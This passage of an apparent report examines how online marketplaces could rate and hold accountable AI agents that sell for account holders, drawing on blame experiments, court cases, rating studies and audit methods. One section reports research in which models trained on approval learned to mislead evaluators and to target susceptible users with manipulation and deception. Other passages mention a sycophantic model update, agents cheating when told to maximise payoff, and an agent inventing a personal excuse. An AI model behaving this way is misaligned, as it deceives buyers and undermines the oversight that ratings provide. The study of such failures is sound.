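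Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that a human did the hacking on an AI's instructions. Participants consistently judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI, even when both performed the same action in different versions of the story. In another variation, participants judged the developer to be an important cause despite its distance from the crime. Including the developer reduced the responsibility participants assigned to the user but not to the AI. When the story separated the AI into a language model and the agentic software that acted on its output, participants assigned more responsibility to the agentic software.

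Bank hacking is a serious crime and the participants were bystanders who had lost nothing, so customers of a business may see things differently. Leo and Huh (2020), in *Who Gets the Blame for Service Failures?*, ran two experiments comparing mistakes by robots with mistakes by human staff. People held the robot less responsible than the human because they thought it had less control over the task, and they held the firm more responsible when a robot had made the mistake.

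These findings can be reconciled if people expect more from a company that chooses to serve customers with a machine than from a private person using an app. Buyers might then have less sympathy for a phone shop than for someone clearing out a flat when the seller's excuse is that an agent falsely said a phone had a new battery. Neither study measured marketplace ratings, so it remains a guess that sympathy would lead to higher ones.

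### Whether one agent's failure hurts the others

One AI agent's failure may lead people to distrust other AI agents, whereas one careless human seller usually gives them no reason to distrust the next. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies, with 3,724 participants, about mistakes in government services such as the allocation of benefits. Participants were more inclined to expect failure from a second algorithm after a first had failed than from a second person after a first had failed, apparently because people see AI systems as more alike than they see humans.

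In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) found something similar for immoral conduct. In their first experiment, with 720 people, immoral behaviour by a chatbot or a human assistant worsened opinions of the whole group the wrongdoer belonged to. In the second, with 684 people, the wrongdoer was named and described only as an AI or a human. The behaviour still worsened opinions of AIs in general, but not of humans in general.

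Some of this generalising is sensible, since agents that run on the same model tend to share its faults. But people are mistaken when they distrust one company's agent because another company's agent was faulty. As with any collective reputation, careful sellers then lose buyers' trust because of other sellers' agents.

### When the buyer doesn't know

In all of these experiments, participants were told that an AI was involved. But Robb's buyer received messages from an account in Robb's name, so he had no obvious reason to think anyone other than Robb had promised to be home. A buyer in that position can only blame the seller, and anyone who reads a complaint about the sale will do the same.

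Hiding the agent does have one advantage for a reputation system. A buyer who thinks the seller lied will rate the account without wondering whose fault it was. If the buyer knows an agent wrote the message, they may excuse the seller and leave no rating, so later buyers get no warning.

But it also makes the complaint less useful. "He told me he was home and he wasn't" sounds like a complaint about Robb's manners, whereas "The seller's AI told me he was home" would show both Robb and Meta where the fault was.

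Account holders have reasons to avoid a label disclosing that they use an agent. If buyers generalise from one bad agent to others, a seller with an honest agent could lose sales by disclosing it. A label might also attract dishonest buyers. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites work by Cohn and colleagues, who found that people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as when dealing with a person, and that dishonest people preferred to deal with machines. A buyer who would be embarrassed to lie to Robb about a scratch might find it easier to lie to Muse.

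Some laws limit concealing the use of an AI agent. Since 2019, California has banned using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a sale. The ban depends on intent, so it may not cover a seller who forgot to mention the agent. The European Union's AI Act instead requires developers to design AI systems that deal directly with people to disclose that they are AI, unless this is obvious.

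A marketplace could test the effect of labels by adding them to a random half of agent-written messages and comparing ratings, complaints and returns. If sales with labelled messages led to just as many returns as the others but fewer bad ratings, buyers would probably be excusing the sellers.

### Who is legally responsible for an agent's promises

Courts and legislatures have mostly refused to let a business blame its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy page, which the chatbot had linked to, did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

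Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this and found the airline negligent for failing to make sure the chatbot was accurate. The tribunal said it made no difference whether the information came from an ordinary page or a chatbot, and that a customer had no duty to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The tribunal handles small claims, so courts do not have to follow its decision.

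California later wrote a similar principle into law. Since January 2026, defendants there who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm or that someone else was also at fault, so the account holder and the developer can each blame the other.

An agent's agreement can also bind its owner. Since 2000, Ontario's Electronic Commerce Act, which covers sales like Robb's, has allowed software and a person to form a contract. The Act lets a person out of the contract if they made a serious mistake while dealing with someone else's software and the software gave them no chance to correct it, but it gives the software's owner no equivalent right. A court would still have to decide whether "Allow Always" gave Muse authority to accept an offer, but Robb could not win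 just because no human had clicked "accept". The US federal E-SIGN Act also recognises contracts made by electronic agents if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law addressed surprising actions by automated systems in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for countries to adopt. Under the model law, a buyer cannot rely on a system's action if the owner could not reasonably have expected it and the buyer knew, or should have known, that the owner did not expect it. A buyer who gets an agent to sell a $2,000 camera for $20 should realise that something has gone wrong, but a buyer who gets a small discount on a keyboard would have no reason to think so.

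Developers' legal risks are less settled. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that job applicants could pursue a discrimination claim against a supplier of screening software, on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent. Employment law has its own definition of an agent, so the ruling doesn't apply directly to marketplaces. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. But it covers only injury, damaged property and destroyed data, so a buyer who overpaid for a phone could not use it.

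Marketplace terms assign responsibility more simply. Amazon's seller agreement makes sellers solely responsible for any action taken under their password. A marketplace with such a rule can suspend a seller's account for an agent's conduct without deciding who was at fault.

For most second-hand sales, a bad rating is the only penalty anyone will bother to impose. Few buyers would go to a tribunal over a wasted trip to collect a keyboard, so it matters more which party receives the rating.

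### Four places to attach the score

A marketplace could score the account, as it does now, or the agent deployment, meaning one seller's agent with its instructions, permissions and memory. It could also score the underlying model or the developer that supplies the agent.

| Score on | Who gains a reason to improve | How to escape a bad score | Who may take unfair blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Account holder | Sell through another account | A seller whose agent ignored instructions |
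| Agent deployment | Whoever configures it | Delete it and set up another | A new user of a badly configured agent |
| Model | Company that trains it | Release it under a new name | Careful sellers using the same model |
| Developer | Company that supplies the agent | Relaunch under another brand | A developer whose customers lie to its agent |

An account score is the hardest score to shift onto somebody else, especially where the marketplace checks sellers' identities. It also covers things no agent controls, such as whether the seller packs the phone properly. But it gives only the account holder an incentive, and the account holder may not know what the agent did and cannot retrain it.

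The laboratory evidence is still a reason to keep it. If marketplaces excused sellers for anything an agent had done, some sellers would blame their agents for lies they had wanted told, and others would delegate to have an excuse. A marketplace could instead excuse sellers only when records show that the agent broke an instruction. That rule would have protected Robb if a buyer had complained about the price $100 below his minimum, because he had set a minimum and Meta admitted the error. The address is a harder case because he had given permission, but a technology reviewer misunderstood the prompt, so the company that wrote it is partly at fault.

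A score for each deployment would help buyers judge the agent they are dealing with. Robb's next buyer would want to know whether Muse was still answering for him and whether it now had to ask before arranging a pickup. But most private sellers make too few sales for such a score to mean much. Whenever a seller changed the agent's settings, the marketplace would also have to either carry over a score that no longer describes the agent or let the seller erase the score.

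Rating the model would combine evidence from many accounts, but also very different conduct. In the simulated repair market, undertreatment was rare among GPT-5.1 sellers told to care only about fairness and universal among those told to maximise their own payoff. A single score for GPT-5.1 would fall between the two, depending on how many sellers had chosen each instruction. The model's developer would be right to object to being judged on that mixture, though it could still try to make the model refuse to cheat whatever the seller's instructions.

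If a new version of an agent starts without a score, its maker escapes a bad record, but if it inherits the old score, its maker gets little immediate credit for fixing the fault.

A developer score would follow the company across versions and affect the party that designs the settings. In the die-roll experiments, changing the interface lowered honesty from about 75 percent to 15 percent. The developer can remove a slider that encourages exaggeration, while an account holder can't redesign it and the maker of the underlying model may never see it.

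Developers could improve such a score without improving their agents. A developer that sold only to established bookshops would look better than one whose customers sell used phones, so a fair comparison would have to use similar goods at similar prices. A developer could also drop sellers who attract complaints. That would help buyers if the sellers were dishonest, but it would hurt sellers who were just inexperienced.

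A marketplace that also develops the AI agent would be publishing a score for itself. Meta owns Marketplace, supplies Muse and investigated Robb's complaint. An outside auditor with access to the message logs would be a more credible judge of which bad ratings to attribute to Muse.

Marketplaces could both keep the account score public and record which agent version handled each sale. The account holder would still have a reason to supervise the agent, and complaints about the same version across many accounts could reach its developer.

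### Proving which agent made the sale

To score agents, a marketplace needs a reliable way to identify them. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues (2024) propose giving each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, an identifier linked to information about other instances of the same system. They compare this to aviation, where investigators can look up both a particular Boeing 747 and the record of all 747s. In a marketplace, such an identifier could connect Robb's sale to his own settings and to every other sale by that version of Muse.

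Commercial schemes focus on agents that spend money. Forkast, a news site, lists Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, Mastercard's Verifiable Intent and American Express's ACE as rivals to become the standard. Under Visa's protocol, agents sign their requests cryptographically so that shops can tell approved agents from unknown bots. In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that works on replacing passwords, set up a working group on authentication for agents.

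A signature of this kind identifies the agent but doesn't show that the agent describes batteries truthfully. A payment scheme also takes effect when the buyer pays, after the seller's agent has written the listing and agreed on a price. Selling agents would have to sign their listings and messages too.

A marketplace can identify an agent most easily when it supplies the agent itself. Meta doesn't need an outside scheme to know when Muse has sent a Marketplace reply. An outside agent that operates a seller's browser may look exactly like the seller, who has little reason to declare it if buyers distrust agents. Marketplaces could reward sellers for declaring their agents, for example by removing a bad rating only when a signed record shows that the agent broke the seller's instructions.

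A public registry could let an agent carry its record from one marketplace to another. *ERC-8004: Trustless Agents*, a 2025 proposal for the Ethereum blockchain, has one registry for agents' identities and another for feedback about them. Each agent's identity is a token that its owner can transfer. This helps when a business is sold, but it also lets someone buy a well-rated identity and run a different agent behind it. To prevent that, the registry would also have to record which software is running, and buyers' ratings would have to restart when the software changes.

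## What buyers' ratings detect and what they miss

A signed record can link a sale to the agent that made it, but somebody still has to notice that the sale went wrong. Buyers notice when a parcel doesn't arrive. They can't tell by taste that their honey isn't organic, and they have no reason to object when an agent sells them a camera for half its value.

### Six kinds of misconduct

| Misconduct | Example | Who suffers | Can the buyer tell? | Likely effect on the rating |
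|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed delivery | The phone never arrives | Buyer | Yes | Falls |
| False claim the buyer can check | "New battery" on a phone that dies by noon | Buyer | Usually, after some use | Falls if the buyer reports it |
| False credence attribute | Ordinary honey sold as organic | Buyer and honest beekeepers | No | None |
| Privacy breach | The agent gives out a home address | Usually the account holder | Yes, but may not mind | Little or none |
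| Harm to third parties | A counterfeit charger that could start a fire | Neighbours and the brand's owner | Rarely | None, or a rise if the charger was cheap |
| Disloyalty to the account holder | A camera sold for half its value | Account holder | The buyer sees a bargain | None, or a rise |

Only the first two kinds reliably give the buyer both the knowledge and the motive to complain. When Muse gave out Matt Robb's address, for example, the buyer was annoyed only because nobody came to the door, and might have given Robb five stars if he had been home.

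Whether a claim is checkable or a credence attribute depends on how much trouble a buyer will take. Yang and colleagues treat product attributes in general as things buyers can't verify, such as "fully waterproof", "organic" and "clinically tested". A buyer could test whether a new watch is waterproof by putting it in water, but few will, and the rest may not find out until they swim with it months after leaving a rating. A marketplace can make some claims easier to check. If it required a photograph of a phone's battery-health screen, a buyer could compare the figure with the one on the phone the day it arrived.

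### Baseball cards under a magnifying glass

To test how well ratings track quality, researchers need a measure of quality that doesn't come from buyers. Jin and Kato (2005), in *Price, Quality and Reputation*, got one by buying baseball cards on eBay and paying professionals to grade them. Collectors score a card out of 10 for wear to its corners, edges and surface and for the centring of the print. A grade 7 card is worth about half as much as the same card at grade 8, but a blurry scan hides the difference, and collectors often use a magnifying glass even with the card in front of them.

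Jin and Kato watched auctions of five well-known cards for seven months in 2001. Buyers paid about 33 percent more for an ungraded card when the seller claimed a grade of 9, and 51 percent more when the seller claimed a 10, than when the seller made moderate claims. Over the following winter, the researchers paid for 107 ungraded cards, roughly half from sellers making the boldest claims and half from sellers making moderate claims or none.

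| | Boldest claims | Moderate or no claims |
|---|---|---|
| Average grade of authentic cards that arrived | 7.30 | 7.37 |
| Fakes and cards that never arrived | 9 | 2 |

Buyers who paid extra for a bold claim were therefore getting no better a card and a greater risk of fraud.

Sellers with higher ratings were less likely to commit fraud by sending a fake card or nothing at all. But among the authentic cards that arrived, the seller's rating had no relationship to the card's grade, so choosing a highly rated seller did not make a buyer more likely to receive a less worn card.

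In a random selection of feedback, Jin and Kato found that most comments were about whether the sale had gone through promptly, and few were about the item's quality. eBay also combined ratings from every category, so a baseball card seller's score might come mostly from buyers of other goods. The study was small, with only 11 frauds, and eBay has changed its rating system several times since. But buyers today have the same difficulty judging whether "excellent condition" was a fair or a generous description.

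The wording of a listing was a useful warning. Sellers who claimed a grade of 9 or 10 had lower ratings on average, and Jin and Kato call such a claim the strongest sign of dishonesty in their data. It was informative because careful sellers described their goods more modestly. If most sellers let an agent write their listings, and the agent describes everything with the same enthusiasm, buyers will lose this warning.

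### Amazon stars and product tests

Baseball cards are an unusual product, but *Navigating by the stars* (De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, 2016) later examined ordinary goods. It compared the average user ratings of 1,272 products in 120 categories with scores from *Consumer Reports*, an American magazine that tests products in laboratories. According to CU Boulder (2016), where de Langhe then taught, of two products, the one with the higher Amazon rating also did better in the tests 57 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

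Many of the averages came from too few ratings to be informative. The averages also failed to predict the resale prices of used products, although durable, reliable goods should hold their value better. More expensive products and premium brands had higher ratings than their test scores justified. Shoppers nevertheless gave the average rating more weight than the price or the number of ratings, and trusted it just as much when only a few people had rated the product. *Should We Reach for the Stars?* (Köcher and Köcher, 2018) replicated the weak link between ratings and test scores.

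The main reply was *Imperfect Progress*, by the consumer researcher Itamar Simonson. He considered the conclusions overstated and questioned the comparison's purpose and evidence. He argued that user reviews often greatly improve people's ability to judge quality, that shoppers decide for themselves how to combine reviews with other information, and that only a small minority consult *Consumer Reports*. If the owner of a vacuum cleaner cares more about how quietly it runs than how much dust it lifts, a rating that differs from the laboratory's may still be a good guide for buyers with the same priorities.

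In *Star wars* (2016), De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein replied that objective performance does matter to consumers, who trust the average rating as a measure of it much more than they should. They accepted Robert Kozinets's separate criticism that their article covered only a small part of what consumers experience.

Simonson's objection is strong for vacuum cleaners but has less force for a selling agent's false claims, because an old battery sold as new wrongs the buyer whatever their tastes. However, the 57 percent figure comes from ratings of products. A seller's rating partly measures whether the item matched its description, which is easier to judge than how the item compares with products the buyer has never owned. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often seller ratings are wrong, but it does suggest that buyers would struggle to notice a battery with 85 percent of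 its capacity when the listing promised 95.

### What diners notice

*Consumer Reviews and Regulation* (2024), a study of New York restaurants, separates the health violations customers can see from those they can't. Chiara Farronato and Georgios Zervas matched Yelp reviews of the restaurants with the city's health inspection records from 2010 to 2016. Inspectors arrive unannounced at least once a year and check for more than 100 kinds of violation. Farronato and Zervas used software to find words in the reviews that predicted each kind.

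Reviews were most informative about problems that diners experience directly. The word "roach" predicted cockroach violations, and "nauseous" predicted food kept at unsafe temperatures. Reviews revealed much less about staff hygiene or building maintenance, because diners don't see, for example, whether the cook washed their hands.

Among restaurants that sometimes sold out on the booking site OpenTable, a review with signs of poor hygiene made selling out less likely in the following weeks, and the hygiene content accounted for about half of the drop. Restaurants that were more visible on Yelp also had fewer violations, but only of the kinds that reviews could reveal. As evidence that visibility caused this, Farronato and Zervas used differences in how often a restaurant's reviewers tended to review businesses in general, which affect the restaurant's visibility but shouldn't otherwise affect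 its kitchen.

This is good evidence that ratings can discipline some kinds of business conduct without affecting others. A selling agent that maximises profit would likewise be honest about batteries but not about organic honey. A high score earned on batteries could also make its claims about honey more believable.

### Praise for an agent that sells too cheaply

When an AI agent harms the seller it acts for, the buyer's rating can go up instead of down. ConsumerAffairs' *Star ratings may be fooling shoppers, a new study finds* describes six experiments by Ying Zeng and colleagues with everyday items such as power banks and projectors. One group rated products they had used, and another read the ratings as possible buyers. The raters were more critical of higher-priced products, and the possible buyers failed to allow for this. Zeng explains that a rating reflects "the quality-to-price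 ratio" rather than quality alone.

This can be true even though expensive products in the Amazon data had higher ratings than their test scores would justify. Both findings can hold if expensive products have attractions that laboratories don't test, such as a handsome design or a famous brand, while a high price also makes buyers harder to please. An agent selling a particular camera can't change its design, only its price. Taking $100 off may well raise a buyer's rating from four stars to five, at the account holder's expense.

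Project Deal, Anthropic's office marketplace, suggests that the account holder won't catch this. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel for the same 69 employees. In two runs, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. Employees exchanged goods only for the 186 deals made in one of the all-Opus runs. The comparisons between models come mainly from the mixed runs, where agents bargained over the same real belongings but nobody carried out the deals.

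| | Opus | Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Price the agent got for a broken folding bike | $65 | $38 |
| Price the agent got for a lab-grown ruby | $65 | $35 |
| Average fairness rating of the agent's deals | 4.05 | 4.06 |

The bike and the ruby are striking cases, but the average difference was also large for a market where the median price was $12. Across the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed run and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got an average of $3.64 more. Opus also paid about $2.45 less as a buyer.

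Participants rated fairness on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), so both averages were almost exactly at the balanced midpoint of 4. Anthropic also asked participants to rank the four sets of purchases and sales their agents had made. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result, a split that could easily be due to chance.

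Project Deal had no public ratings, so it can't show how a score would have changed. It is still relevant to detection because people can't report a loss they haven't noticed, and its participants were unusually well placed to notice one. They saw the results of all four runs side by side, whereas someone selling a bike on Facebook Marketplace sees one price and never learns that another agent would have got $27 more. They were also answering a survey, so they didn't have to worry about lost sales or retaliation.

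The evidence has limits. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and Anthropic gave each of them $100 to start with. An average of 4 could also come from deals that were unfair in opposite directions. And $38 may be a reasonable price for a broken bike without being the best one available.

Some failures were easy to see. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. He would almost certainly notice the duplicate when he collected it, but weak bargaining leaves no such evidence.

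Buyers may be just as unaware that a seller's agent has driven a hard bargain. Items sold by Opus averaged $24.18 when Haiku represented the buyer and $18.63 when Opus represented both sides, although the items differed. A buyer's own agent may therefore not protect them, especially since the AI buyers in the catalogue market preferred listings with invented features.

### How long a rise in bad ratings takes to show

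Even when buyers notice misconduct and some report it, a marketplace has to distinguish the extra complaints from ordinary bad luck. Suppose an account makes 200 sales a month, and an update to its agent raises the share of buyers it misleads from 1 percent to 3 percent. That means six misled buyers a month instead of two. If half of misled buyers notice, and a fifth of those leave a bad rating, the four extra victims produce

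4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4 extra bad ratings a month

The account was already getting about 2 bad ratings a month, mostly for things like late parcels. That number varies by chance. If complaints arrive independently, the standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, is roughly the square root of the expected number. Over t months the account would normally get 2t bad ratings, give or take √(2t), and the fault adds 0.4t. The rise reaches two standard deviations, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, when

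0.4t = 2√(2t)

This gives t = 50. After 50 months, the account has about 120 bad ratings, when it would normally have about 100, give or take 10. By then the agent has misled 200 more buyers than it would have without the fault, and the developer has probably replaced the agent several times.

Suppose that 1,000 such accounts use the same agent. In one month they would normally receive about 2,000 bad ratings, with a standard deviation of about 45. The fault adds 400, which is almost nine standard deviations. The rise would pass two standard deviations after a day and a half of sales, although buyers need longer than that to use their phones and post ratings. Pooling the ratings lets the marketplace act within a month instead of after four years, but it doesn't reduce the number of victims needed to reveal the fault, because those first sales also include about 200 extra misled buyers.

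The calculation relies on these assumptions:

- The marketplace knows the normal rate of bad ratings, and nothing else changes it.
- Each complaint is independent of the others.
- The fault is equally common in all 1,000 accounts and begins at the same time.
- The marketplace knows which accounts use the agent.
- Buyers remain as likely to notice and report as before.

Independence is the least realistic assumption. A courier strike or a holiday rush affects many accounts together, and pooling doesn't average that out. If such events typically move the total by 10 percent, or 200 bad ratings a month, the extra 400 is just under two standard deviations instead of almost nine. The marketplace can largely correct for this by comparing the 1,000 accounts with similar accounts that don't use the agent, since a courier strike would affect both groups. A developer could do better still by first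 giving an update to a random half of its accounts and comparing the two halves.

The 50-month figure also depends on the background rate of negative ratings. Nosko and Tadelis found a rate of 0.39 percent on eBay. At that rate, the account would normally get 0.78 negative ratings a month instead of 2, and the same fault would take about 20 months to show.

Two standard deviations is a low threshold, and about 23 of every 1,000 honest accounts would cross it by luck at any one check. Even so, a faulty account has only about an even chance of having crossed it by month 50, because its count also varies by chance. A marketplace that suspended every account that crossed the threshold would punish many careful sellers, so the alert is better used to start an investigation.

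Pooling ratings across accounts does little to reveal faults in credence attributes, and nothing if no buyer notices them. If one misled buyer in a hundred notices, instead of half, the fault adds only 8 bad ratings a month across all 1,000 accounts. With 2,000 bad ratings a month from other causes, the increase would take more than ten years to reach two standard deviations.

### Agents trained to win approval

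The last assumption, that buyers stay equally likely to report, fails if the agent can influence them. In the example, the fault raises bad ratings from 2 to 2.4 a month. If the agent talks one in six unhappy buyers out of leaving a bad rating, the number falls back to 2, though the agent misleads just as many people. A developer who trains an agent on its ratings would reward this behavior.

Experiments show that chatbots can learn to please the people who judge them without serving them better. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that rewards answers people are likely to approve. They then gave people three to ten minutes to check the model's answers to reading questions and programming tasks. The training did not make the answers more accurate, but it made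 people more likely to accept wrong ones, even though nobody had asked the model to mislead them.

Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on approval from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). The models learned to manipulate and deceive users to get that approval. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. Filtering out bad answers during training helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. A selling agent that learned to do this could keep an excellent average rating while cheating the few buyers least likely to complain.

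OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with real users. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because the model had become too flattering. The company later explained that it had started training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check. People who tried the update before release had seemed to like it, so OpenAI got little warning from the approval data.

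*Moloch's Bargain* (2025), by Batu El and James Zou, is the study closest to selling. El and Zou trained small models to write product pitches that would appeal to simulated shoppers. Sales rose by 6.3 percent and deceptive marketing by 14 percent, even though the models were told to remain truthful. The models were rewarded for sales rather than ratings, and the shoppers never received a product that could disappoint them.

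That difference favours marketplaces because a buyer who rates a phone after a month knows more about what they are rating than someone who judges a chatbot's answer after five minutes. The agent's charm is also less likely to sway the buyer if the battery has failed by then. A developer could reward agents for few product returns after 30 days instead of high ratings after one day. It could also keep some ratings out of training and use them only to check the agent's conduct, though the agent's messages would still influence what those buyers wrote.

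An agent can win a buyer's approval with false claims that have nothing to do with the product. During Project Deal, a Claude agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog apologised for a slow reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic thinks the model was imitating a person chatting online. The remark did no obvious harm, but a buyer might rate a late parcel less harshly if the seller appears to be moving house.

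### Audits, test purchases and message logs

Other ways of checking on a selling agent have weaknesses too, but they don't all miss the same conduct.

| Method | What it finds best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers' ratings | Missed deliveries and obvious defects | Credence claims, losses to the account holder |
| Message logs | Angry buyers who never rate, and promises the agent made | Buyers who don't know that anything is wrong |
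| Test purchases | False claims that an expert or laboratory can check | Rare faults, and harm to the account holder |
| Audits of records | Broken instructions, privacy breaches and unsupported claims | Anything the records omit |

In *Canary in the e-Commerce Coal Mine*, Masterov, Mayer and Tadelis tested message logs using data on a fifth of eBay's US buyers from June 2011. They examined one purchase per buyer, choosing a bad one if the buyer had reported any. A purchase counted as bad if it led to a dispute, a neutral or negative rating, a low star rating or an attempt to reverse the payment. They then searched buyers' post-payment messages for words such as "damaged" and "annoyed".

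About 85 percent of the buyers sent no message, and 4 percent of those reported a bad experience. Among buyers who sent a neutral message, 13 percent reported one, as did more than a third of those who sent a negative message. The pattern held after the team accounted for item type and differences between buyers and sellers. Buyers were also more likely to stop buying on eBay after dealing with sellers who received more negative messages.

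A message log can preserve evidence that never reaches the ratings. Masterov and colleagues point out that a buyer may threaten to post a bad review, get a refund and then not post it, which leaves no public trace of the problem. But judging from their figures, about half of the reported bad experiences came from buyers who sent no message. Most buyers who sent a negative message reported nothing further, so a negative message alone doesn't prove misconduct.

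For an account with 200 sales a month, those figures suggest about 15 negative messages a month normally. Suppose that three in five buyers who notice a false claim write to complain. The faulty update described above would then add 1.2 messages a month and still take about 42 months to stand out, hardly better than ratings. The content of the messages is more useful than their number. If the marketplace counted only complaints that the item didn't match its description, and the account normally got one of those a month, the fault would show in about three months. Language models can sort messages this way much more reliably than searching for angry words can.

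The log also contains the agent's side of the conversation. Software could flag an agreed price below the account holder's minimum, or a home address sent before a sale, without waiting for a complaint. Weak bargaining is harder to catch, because an agent that sells a bike for $38 may have broken no instruction. The marketplace could copy Project Deal's method and rerun a sample of negotiations with a different agent to see what price it gets. Reading private messages on this scale intrudes on privacy, and sellers who dislike it may move their conversations elsewhere.

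Test purchases can reveal problems that ordinary buyers can't see. For *Agencies Can Improve Efforts to Address Risks Posed by Changing Counterfeits Market* (2018), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, used undercover identities to buy 47 items from third-party sellers on popular shopping sites. The brands' owners then tested them. All 15 pairs of shoes were authentic, but six of nine travel mugs, one of ten phone chargers and all 13 cosmetics were counterfeit. A buyer happy with a cheap mug might never have discovered that it was fake. GAO chose products that counterfeiters often copy, so these rates are weak evidence of how common counterfeits are in online shopping generally.

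Each test purchase is expensive but much more informative than a rating. In the example above, one account needed 10,000 sales before anyone could tell from its ratings that the share of misled buyers had risen from 1 percent to 3 percent. If an expert could spot every false claim, about 100 test purchases would give roughly the same evidence. At $100 each, they would cost $10,000 before resale, which is too much for most account holders but affordable for a developer with 1,000 account holders. Checking an item can be much cheaper than buying it: professional grading cost the card collectors in Jin and Kato's study only $6 to $20 a card. The test buyer must seem like an ordinary customer, because an agent that treats vulnerable customers differently may be honest with anyone who sounds like an inspector.

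Inspectors also make mistakes and exercise discretion. Farronato and Zervas found that New York restaurants' scores bunched suspiciously at 13 points, the worst score that still earns an A. Which inspector visited explained more of the variation in scores than the restaurant's observable characteristics did. Inspections are also infrequent, and only 41 percent of restaurants with an A kept it at the first inspection of the next cycle. Zervas concludes in INFORMS's *Can Online Reviews Replace Health Inspectors?* (2026) that reviews and regulation "work best as complements rather than substitutes".

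Marketplaces could use complaints to decide which sellers to audit. Suppose 100 of 10,000 accounts use an agent that makes false claims, and half of those 100 are among the 1,000 accounts with the most complaints. Random audits would find one faulty account per 100 audits, while audits of those 1,000 accounts would find five. But complaints would not lead auditors to a seller whose customers don't notice that honey labeled organic is ordinary honey, so the marketplace would still need to audit some accounts at random.
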